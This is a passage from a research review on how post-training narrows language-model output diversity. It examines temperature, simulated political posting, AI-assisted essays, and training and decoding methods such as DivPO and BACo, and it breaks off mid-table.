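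Some of this agreement is desirable. All ten of the model's answers about eating watermelon seeds were that they pass harmlessly through the body, and ten different answers would have been worse. Agreement is less desirable when a question has several reasonable answers, such as whether to raise taxes, but TruthfulQA can't show whether a model repeats itself as much on those questions.

For two other families, Liu could test the stages separately:

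| Model | Clusters, base | After fine-tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 |
| Zephyr, from Mistral-7B | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, from Llama 3.1 8B | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr and Tülu 3 lost very little variety. Liu identifies preference training as the main cause of collapse, because the share of Zephyr's questions with only one cluster rose from 1.5% to 4% at that stage, or from three questions to eight. But Zephyr's average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount during fine-tuning as during preference training, and Tülu 3 became slightly more varied after preference training and reinforcement learning. These results agree better with the finding from Olmo 3, that the loss at each stage depends on the recipe, than with Liu's explanation.

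Safety data enter the comparison in work by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on general instructions, then trained copies of it on a mixture of general and safety preferences. PPO and DPO were two of the methods. KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with further fine-tuning. A judge model then checked how often each copy answered harmful requests, using one set of requests similar to the training data and two unfamiliar sets:

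| Method | Similar requests | Unfamiliar set 1 | Unfamiliar set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO, PPO and KTO all made the 16 answers to a prompt more alike in meaning than fine-tuning alone did. ORPO did not, and it was the least safe of the four. When the researchers averaged embedding distance with measures of wording and entailment, the methods scored about the same.

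The safety examples may not have caused the loss of variety, even though the results look like a trade-off between safety and variety. ORPO includes ordinary fine-tuning in its objective and stayed closest to the original model, which could explain both its weaker safety and its greater variety. Repeated refusals probably didn't cause the uniformity, at least for DPO, which refused no more than 2.2% of harmless requests. The experiment did not include copies trained by the same methods on the general preferences alone. If those copies lost just as much variety, the safety examples would not be the cause. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity, so it can't show whether the less varied models were more civil.

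Safety training may not even affect variety in a consistent direction. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate respondents to a Taiwanese election survey, and safety training appeared to narrow one model's answers and widen another's.

### Whether temperature can restore variety

Raising the temperature would be the easiest remedy, since it needs no retraining, but researchers disagree about whether it works. Janiak and colleagues conclude that tuning the temperature can largely make up for the variety that preference training removes, while Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made while the model writes can solve the problem by itself.

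Neither experiment settles the question. Janiak and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. At 0.1 a model almost always picks the most probable word, and at 1.0 it samples words according to the probabilities it learned. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 restores the variety that the low temperature suppressed, which is different from the variety that training removed. At 1.0, the outputs of the models trained with DPO, PPO and KTO were still less varied in meaning than those of the fine-tuned model.

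Karouzos and colleagues sampled every finished model at a temperature of 0.6 and varied the temperature only for the base model. At 1.0, the base model's output was only modestly more varied. If the finished models gained variety in the same proportion, they would recover only a small part of a loss of more than 60%, but nobody tested this.

Liu did test temperatures above 1.0, with 50 questions and five answers to each. The share of questions on which all five of Qwen3-14B's answers fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore restored some variety in wording, but a good deal of uniformity remained. The count does not measure the quality of the additional answers.

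*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this. It distinguishes precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible text, from recall, the share of all plausible text that the model can produce. Gibberish raises distinct-*n* and embedding distance but not recall.

If a model gives word $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks that word with probability

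$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability, although only a few words make sense at most points in a sentence. Suppose a model has a favourite next word with a probability of 90% and one good alternative with 9%. A thousand unsuitable words share the remaining 1%. The formula gives these results:

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | All unsuitable words |
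|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 13% | 29% |

Up to 1.0, raising the temperature mostly increases the chance of picking the good alternative. Above 1.0, it mostly increases the chance of picking an unsuitable word, because there are so many of them. Even a small chance per word adds up over a long text. If each word has a 99% chance of being suitable, a hundred-word reply has a 37% chance of containing no unsuitable words. If each word has a 94% chance, that falls to 0.2%.

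Verine and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified language model. As the temperature increases, recall typically rises and then falls, ending below its level at a temperature of 1.0. Precision falls throughout.

The same arithmetic shows why training matters more than temperature. If post-training had cut the good alternative from 9% to 0.1% and given the lost share to the favourite, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the alternative to only 0.7%. Unsuitable words would then make up about 32% of the choices. Verine and colleagues argue that a model needs training for coverage before temperature can be a useful control, and they propose changes to the training objective to provide it.

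Most systems also exclude the least likely words, which prevents much of the nonsense but can exclude rare good words too. When Liu restricted Qwen3-14B to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster rose from 28.5% to 33.5%.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. A developer who runs an assistant at a temperature of 0.1 or 0.6 can probably get some more variety by raising the temperature to 1.0. Janiak and colleagues found that this did not reduce factual accuracy, although it made answers less concise. Above 1.0, the gains are likely to shrink as errors increase. A useful test for political argument would be to generate replies at several temperatures, have people discard the incoherent ones, and count the distinct arguments that remain.

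## Political posts and essays written with general-purpose models

Most people who write about politics with a model use an assistant that already has safety training and a default style. Its writing can lose variety by becoming bland, so that a socialist's post and a nationalist's both end by calling for dialogue. It can also lose variety through caricature, so that every post for one side repeats the same slogans.

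When a model caricatures both sides of a debate, the posts on each side can become more uniform while the average embedding distance across all posts rises. Suppose half the posts support each side, and the mean distance is 0.5 between posts on the same side and 0.6 between posts on opposite sides. The overall mean is about 0.55. If the model exaggerates both sides, those distances might become 0.3 and 0.9, which would raise the overall mean to 0.60.

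### Imitating voters in the 2024 US election

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) asked models to imitate 1,186 real users of X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. A classifier labelled at least 50 earlier posts by each user as pro-Democratic, neutral or pro-Republican. Each user's leaning was the average of these labels, from −1 (consistently Democratic) to +1 (consistently Republican).

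Six models, a larger and a smaller one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, then replied to posts that these people had answered themselves. The zero-shot prompt gave only the leaning score and an explanation of the scale. The few-shot prompt gave the person's username, profile and 30 of their posts instead of the score. Both prompts asked for a reply of no more than 100 characters. Only the prompt changed, and the researchers measured toxicity and variety of vocabulary.

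Adding the 30 posts to the prompt made most models far more partisan. When the larger DeepSeek model imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% without the posts to 95% with them. When it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The paper's counts of replies also allow a comparison with what people wrote:

| Author of the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
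|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, 30 posts | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini, leaning only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini, 30 posts | 42% | 36% | 22% |

People often reply to political posts without taking a party's side. After reading 30 of a person's posts, DeepSeek nearly always took a side in its replies. When it had only the person's political leaning score, its overall mix of opinions was close to the human one, but it often assigned individuals the wrong opinion. Gemini behaved differently, so this exaggeration depends on the model.

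DeepSeek also overused political symbols. Of its few-shot pro-Democratic replies, 66% contained an emoji and 71% a hashtag, compared with 13% and 4% of those written by people. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones.

Nudo and colleagues describe this overuse as strongest with the few-shot prompt, which is true of emojis but not consistently of hashtags. When the prompt gave DeepSeek only the political leaning, 83% of its pro-Democratic replies contained a hashtag. Among pro-Republican replies, hashtags became rarer in five of the six models once the prompt included real posts. The hashtags therefore seem to come from the models' default style for partisan writing, which real examples partly corrected.

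The models' partisan replies also had a narrower vocabulary than people's, but only in large samples, where the same words kept returning. In small samples, the models' words were more varied. The pro-Republican replies are easiest to compare because their total word counts are similar. Excluding common words such as "the", people used 4,434 different words out of 11,550, while DeepSeek used 3,671 out of 11,782 with the few-shot prompt and 2,793 out of 12,748 with the zero-shot prompt. Account names may explain some of the gap, since nearly every human reply mentioned one and the researchers do not list them among the items they removed.

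### Whether the imitations were more toxic

Nudo and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. About 5% of the human replies passed that threshold. Few of the zero-shot replies did, but the few-shot prompt made toxic replies more common, and both Google models exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked each few-shot reply against the 30 posts in its prompt. If the reply has toxicity $t$ and the posts have toxicities $r_1,\dots,r_{30}$, its percentile is

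$$P(t)=\frac{100}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\mathbf{1}(r_j\le t)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if post $j$ is no more toxic than the reply and 0 otherwise. A model that matched the person's usual range would average about the 50th percentile, and would match or exceed all 30 posts about once in 31 replies. Most of the models averaged above the 50th percentile. The Google models had a sharp peak at the 100th, where a reply is at least as toxic as anything in the prompt.

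These percentiles do not show what share of the replies were more toxic than the person's own reply to the same post. People may be ruder when they answer a political opponent than in the rest of their posts. If so, a faithful imitation would also rank above the 50th percentile. Ranking the real replies the same way would show whether this is the case.

Safety training probably explains why the zero-shot replies were so mild, and Nudo and colleagues suggest that adding a user's posts weakens the effect of that training. Churina and Jaidka found that few-shot prompts did not make GPT-3.5 more toxic, but they did not ask it to impersonate a particular person. Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to ordinary training, which they think favours slogans and labels because these help the model predict the surrounding text. They did not test either explanation on a base model. They also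 conclude that the wording of the prompt did not cause the exaggeration, but they tried only two prompts. Both included the instruction to reply "according to your profile", which could itself encourage the model to exaggerate.

### Telling a model's replies from a person's

Caricature and blandness should both make a model's posts recognisable. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from those of nine open models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's main US politics forum, imitating particular users or, on Bluesky, groups of similar users.

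When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. People find the task harder. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used human readers instead of classifiers, concluded that models can generate realistic Reddit-style discussions.

Toxicity was among the most useful clues for distinguishing nearly every model's text from human writing. Pagan and colleagues do not report whether the models were more or less toxic than people, and Nudo and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the prompt. Emotional tone also differed persistently. Words for positive emotion, affection and optimism often helped identify model text, as did words related to aggression and power on Reddit.

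Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human by adding one element at a time. Adding a description of the user hardly helped. Ten of the user's real replies reduced the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and relevant earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning on the platform's posts made some assistants harder to detect but several base models easier. Even the best combinations usually left accuracy at 75% or higher.

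Toxicity became a relatively more important clue on X and Reddit after these changes. The gap in toxicity may not have grown, though, because a clue also becomes relatively more important when others, such as missing hashtags, disappear.

Replies that sounded more human were also less similar to the person's real reply, with median embedding similarity falling from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. A model can therefore learn a forum's tone without learning the arguments people make there.

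Another part of the experiment gives indirect evidence of how varied the replies were. Each model wrote 20 replies to every post, and a second classifier picked the one that looked most human. This typically reduced detection by 5 to 10 points, but it hardly helped the assistant Qwen 2.5. Pagan and colleagues suspect that Qwen's 20 replies were too similar for the choice to matter. The replies could also have been quite different but all recognisably machine-written.

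### Base models and uncensored models

In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, text from base models was harder to detect than text from assistants. The researchers suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, makes its style more regular. This fits the loss of variety in Olmo 3's post-training, but it does not show that safety training is the cause, because assistants are also trained to follow instructions, answer questions and use a particular format. The clearest comparison is between the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, because the two Mistral models came from different releases.

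If safety training caused blandness, removing it should restore some of the missing variety. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) used "uncensored" versions of two Llama models, which would discuss controversial subjects without refusing. They simulated 100 Italian users discussing the issues of the 2022 election over 21 days, and drew the users' political leanings, activity and average toxicity from real Twitter data. The simulated posts still varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones, and the researchers describe the simulated posts' style as biased towards neutrality.

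Refusals are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Composta and colleagues did not run the ordinary versions of the same models, so the uncensored versions might still have been more varied. An uncensored model may also retain other effects of its post-training.

Their detailed toxicity results are hard to interpret. For hostility within a coalition, they correlated simulated and real toxicity across four coalitions, and about 98% of the correlations were not statistically significant. With only four values, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so even a fairly accurate simulation would usually fall short of that threshold. The correlations also compare coalitions, so they do not measure how much individual posts differ.

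### A separate model for each kind of user

Researchers can avoid a single default voice by training models on the writing of different groups. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) grouped Bluesky users into 25 clusters by what they wrote, liked and reposted, then fine-tuned four models on each cluster. They hoped to remove the familiar "AI" style, which they associate with distinctive vocabulary and sentence structures (citing Reinhart and colleagues, 2025).

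The researchers tested the results on SimBench, which asks multiple-choice questions and compares the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Average of 25 fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Minitaur 8B | 13.23 | 12.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.42 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −34.87 | −26.87 |

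Three of the four models came closer to human answers on average. The exception was Minitaur, which other researchers had already trained to imitate human behaviour.

SimBench does not measure how varied a model's writing is. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that assigns support a probability of 60% scores well, even if it would defend every answer with the same sentence. The benchmark is also a weak test of whether a group of models covers the range of human opinion. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues mixed the 25 versions of Minitaur in proportions chosen to match the full spread of human answers, and the mixture scored 17.08. When they chose the proportions to match only the most common answer to each question, it scored 17.05. Both mixtures beat the best single version, which scored 14.60, so combining models helped, but including minority opinions in the target barely changed the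 score.

Fine-tuning also made Qwen's discussions slightly less recognisable. A classifier identified them 99.99% of the time when Qwen was only prompted with a personality description, and 95.3% of the time after fine-tuning. This agrees with Pagan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning helps some assistants. Neither figure measures how much the posts differed from one another, and the researchers did not measure toxicity.

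Qwen was the only assistant model of the four. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues mostly chose base models because earlier evidence suggested that instruction tuning reduces the variety of answers. Qwen had by far the lowest SimBench score, but it comes from a different model family, so its score does not isolate the effect of safety training.

### Essays written with an assistant

People who write with a model can reject any text that doesn't sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how much of their own position writers keep. They asked 100 people in the US to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

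Of those 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, generating less than 40% of their text with it. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o classified each essay as for the idea, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model, a statistically significant difference.

This is a relative increase, so it does not mean that nearly 70% of writers switched to neutrality. For example, if 40% of the essays written without a model were neutral, about 68% of heavy users' essays would be neutral.

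It is also unclear how much of the increase the model caused. The study assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without it would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without access, the increase across everyone with access would be about 34%.

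Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey what their writers thought. But the questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to language models and creativity, not money and happiness, so the essays can't be compared with the writers' prior opinions. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with their essays as other writers were with theirs.

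Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. Pronouns were half as common in the heavy users' essays. For political argument, this could mean more evidence but fewer accounts of how a policy has affected someone's life.

The essays were not about politics, and the researchers did not score their toxicity. The researchers suggest that preference training might produce text designed to convince as many people as possible, but they did not compare models with and without it, so safety training is at most a suspected cause.

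### Asking only for corrections

Abdulhai and colleagues tested what happens when a writer finishes a draft before asking a model for help. They used 86 student essays from 2021, each arguing for or against self-driving cars. Human experts had commented on the drafts, and the students had revised them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

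Some corrections changed the argument. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. In a "grammar" edit, Claude Haiku reversed this reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new reason did not support.

The models' edits also made the language more emotional, so a model's prose can be impersonal and still have an emotional tone. General revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, whereas the students' own revisions barely changed either.

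Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models moved the essays' embeddings a long way in a common direction, while the students' revisions moved them a little in many directions. They treat this as a sign of homogenisation. But moving every essay in the same direction does not necessarily make the essays more alike. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two original embeddings and an edit adds the same vector $v$ to both, then

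$$(x_i+v)-(x_j+v)=x_i-x_j$$

The essays are exactly as far apart as before. To show that variety fell, the researchers would need to compare the distances between the finished essays. Their plot of the money essays is more suggestive of a drop, because those by heavy users form a tight cluster, but the plot was made with t-SNE, which can distort distances.

### Rewritten stories, abstracts and speeches

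To compare the spread of writing styles, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025, since published in Nature Human Behaviour). They scored each text for complexity by averaging five features, including the range of vocabulary and the distance between related words in a sentence.

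According to the study's abstract, rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, fell by 11% to 29%. The main results table covers two of the twelve instructions the researchers used. In that table, variance fell by 16% to 51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific abstracts.

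Meaning changed little by the researchers' measure, as 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This result calls for caution because a reversed reason, like the one in Abdulhai and colleagues' example of the grammar edit, may barely change an embedding.

These variance figures do not cover political speeches. For those, Sourati and colleagues measured whether a classifier could still identify the speaker's party, gender and age group. They used the longest speeches of 710 members of Congress, about 4,000 words from each, and balanced the sample by all three traits. They trained classifiers on the original speeches and then applied them to the rewritten ones. The scores are F1, and the last column is calculated from the others:

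| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Loss of the advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

The classifiers labelled more speakers as Democrats after rewriting, and most of their errors about party were Republicans labelled as Democrats. Editing thus seems to blur the party differences that DeepSeek exaggerated when it impersonated each party's supporters.

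Some of the lost accuracy may come from the test itself. A classifier trained on the original speeches can fail on rewritten ones because the style is unfamiliar, even if the rewritten Republican and Democratic speeches still differ. The speeches also run from the 1870s to the 2010s, so modernising the old prose could reduce the accuracy of a classifier that had linked a party with the language of a period. Training new classifiers on the rewritten speeches would show how much of the difference between the parties remained.

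Sourati and colleagues suggest two causes: pretraining rewards the most likely wording, and preference training reflects the tastes of a small group of raters. They used only finished assistants and did not score toxicity, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations or show whether safety training contributed. A first step would be to have a base model and its assistant version continue speeches by members of each party, then compare the results.

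## Methods that aim to keep variety while reducing toxicity

Preference training can make a model repeat one wording even when raters see almost no difference between it and the alternatives. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what the training rewards, which examples it uses, or how the trained model generates text. Most measured variety and quality but not toxicity, so their results rarely show whether restoring variety also brings back abusive text.

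### Why preference training narrows output

Preference training raises a model's reward, the score that predicts raters' choices. It also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from which training began. A setting called β controls the strength of this penalty. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain, both PPO and DPO have the same ideal result:

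$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the reference model, and $r(y)$ is its reward.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two phrasings, and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.1, the trained model is $e^{1}$, or 2.7, times as likely to use the higher-reward phrasing as the other, so it uses them 73% and 27% of the time. If β is 0.02, the ratio is $e^{5}$, or 148, and the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%.

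In the standard model of raters' choices, a reward difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer the higher-scoring phrasing. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that training weights each response by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power of 1/β. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If two responses are equally likely before training, 80% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.1, a fully optimized model produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

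Raising β would weaken this effect, but it would also keep the model closer to the reference model and so preserve more of any abusive language that training was meant to remove. The formula assumes that training reaches its ideal result, which real training may not. It also does not explain variety lost before preference training, such as the variety Olmo 3 lost during fine-tuning.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the raters' choices as well as the formula. They argue that people prefer familiar text, so a response gains reward simply for being typical. If $w$ is the strength of this bias and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward a response deserves, the ideal result becomes

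$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+w/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time. If $w$ and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the exponent to 6, and the split becomes 92% to 8%.

To test whether raters favor familiar text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. In these pairs, the answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for clear writing.

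Neither explanation requires raters to care about abuse, which fits the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found in summaries.

### Separate settings for variety and closeness

The usual penalty combines two quantities. One is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses. The other is cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds improbable. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight, so that training maximises

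$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weight α rewards variety, and β now controls only closeness to the reference model. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Ordinary preference training is the case where α equals β. In the earlier example, setting β to 0.02 produced a split of 99.3% to 0.7%. If the developer keeps that β but raises α to 0.1, the split returns to 73% to 27%. The value of β makes no difference here because the reference model finds both phrasings equally likely.

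If the reference model makes a clear sentence 1,000 times as likely as a garbled one, and the reward model scores them equally, ordinary training preserves the ratio of 1,000 to 1. With the new settings, β/α is 0.2 and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. Training with a high α therefore depends more on the reward model to score bad writing lower.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole texts. It makes the probabilities of complete responses more equal without changing their ranking, unlike ordinary temperature, which acts on each word separately.

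Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Their method balanced variety and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures. When the comparison also included DPO with more selective sampling methods, their method did best on six of the nine pairs. Quality still fell as the method's α setting rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense.

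In a separate test on mathematics, extra variety helped when the model could make many attempts but hurt when it had only one. Even a whole-text temperature of 1.1 reduced the share of easy school problems solved in one attempt from 34.2% with DPO to 24.3%. On hard problems with 128 attempts, it raised the success rate from 48.8% to 58.3%.

Slocum and colleagues also tried the method on political opinions. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass, an online test, and GPT-4o mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. With the method at a whole-text temperature of 2, positions on the typical statement varied more than with DPO, and about as much as with DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.4. Some of the printed responses from DPO at 1.4 contain strings of gibberish.

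One statement was that class divides people more than nationality does. In the printed examples, the DPO model's response discusses both and calls for "a nuanced understanding", while the new model's response argues that class often matters more and quotes the political philosopher Frantz Fanon. The quotation would need to be checked, because models can invent quotations. The ratings cover only the position a response takes, so they do not show whether the range of arguments also grew.

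The researchers did not measure toxicity, but their formula suggests what to expect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that cites a study to one that tells a personal story, and 80% prefer a civil reply to an insulting one. If the reference model finds the replies in each pair equally likely and β is 0.1, the less popular replies would appear this often:

| α | Whole-text temperature | Personal story | Insulting reply |
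|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 27% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 40% | 20% |

A moderate α brings back the personal story while keeping the insult rare, because raters agree more about the insult. When α is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, including the fifth who chose the insult. The method therefore works best when nearly everyone rejects the abuse. People often disagree about sarcasm, so it would probably return early as α rises. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data used in their study, and much of that disagreement may be noise that a higher α would also preserve.

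### Training on rare but good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO formula and change the examples. DPO usually learns from the best and worst of several answers to a prompt. Their method, DivPO, chooses the pair differently:

1. The model writes a set of answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another.
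3. The program takes the rarest answer from the top group as the preferred example.
4. It takes the most ordinary answer from the bottom group as the rejected example.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and the developer sets the width of each group to 30% of the range. Any answer that scores 7 or more can then be the preferred one, so an unusual answer scoring 7.5 can be chosen over a conventional one scoring 10. The developer can measure rarity by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another model to judge it.

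One task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Among valid outputs, the share of different names, cities and occupations averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods generated new examples during training. All three had nearly the same quality scores.

The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO. That figure is for lists of five keywords for a story, and it came with a 6.4% drop in quality. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs, the same setting gave only 15% more distinct words than DPO, with quality about 2% lower. Much of the variety in a story's plan may therefore disappear when a conventional model writes the full text. A political assistant that first lists possible arguments and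 then drafts a post could have the same problem.

The DivPO experiments included no political arguments and did not measure toxicity. If the reward model penalises abuse, DivPO's rule for rejected answers could be a weakness. The rule picks the most ordinary answer in the lowest-scoring group, so it would often reject a common insult but rarely an original one. With a wide threshold, DivPO might even choose a mildly abusive reply as the preferred example because it is unusual.

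In the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs in which a correctly formatted answer was preferred to an incorrectly formatted one, to stop quality from declining. A developer could similarly limit toxicity by adding pairs in which a civil reply is preferred to an abusive one, and by barring any reply above a toxicity limit from the preferred group.

### Switching between a base model and an assistant

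*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Llama 3 8B base model with the assistant built from it, using ten responses to each of a set of everyday chatbot requests. The base model's responses to a request fell into 8.13 groups by meaning on average, compared with 2.58 for the assistant. However, the base model's average quality score was only 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the assistant.

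The researchers' method, BACo, uses both models to write a single response. Under its most successful rule, the assistant writes the next token if its first choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the program checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If it is below a chosen threshold, meaning that many continuations are plausible, the base model writes the next token. If it is above the threshold, the assistant does. The program switches models only between words.

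With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the base model might generate the word after "Rent control", where no continuation has a probability above 15%. The assistant would generate the word after "the United", where "States" has a probability of 95%. If the threshold is raised, the base model generates more of the text.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on instructions, chatbot requests and stories, using 11 measures of variety and two of quality. They plotted variety against quality for each method at several settings and measured the area under the curve. The area averaged 0.403 for BACo, 0.261 for the best alternative and 0.186 for the assistant with its temperature varied. But on variety of wording alone, the assistant supplied 49% of the best trade-offs and BACo 25%. Wang and colleagues attribute the assistant's result to the long, poor-quality text it produced at high temperatures.

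Four expert annotators found BACo's responses more varied than the assistant's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 versus 2.83 on the first set and 3.83 versus 3.44 on the second. But BACo may not write better than the assistant normally does, because the assistant's automatic quality score was 5.93 in this comparison, well below its 7.62 in the earlier test. The researchers may have used a setting that made the assistant's output more varied but worse.

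The main evaluation did not measure toxicity or test political argument separately. Wang and colleagues warn that greater variety might amplify harmful output and recommend adding a content filter. The risk could be considerable in politics. Many words could plausibly follow "The people who wrote this bill are", so the base model would supply the next one. If that word were an insult, the assistant would have to continue from there.

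The base model in BACo also contributes most at the beginning of a response. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites earlier evidence that alignment mostly changes a model's first few tokens. BACo may therefore weaken safety training where that training has the most effect. A developer could test this by letting the assistant write the first sentence, then comparing toxicity and variety with ordinary BACo.

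BACo needs no further training but requires access to both models. High thresholds also made some responses stop early. The researchers suggest detecting these by length and restarting them.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. They can also ask for answers from the "tails of the distribution", each with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining.

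They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. In the story results below, diversity is the mean embedding distance as a percentage, and another model judged quality on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Diversity: one | List | With probabilities | Quality: one | List | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
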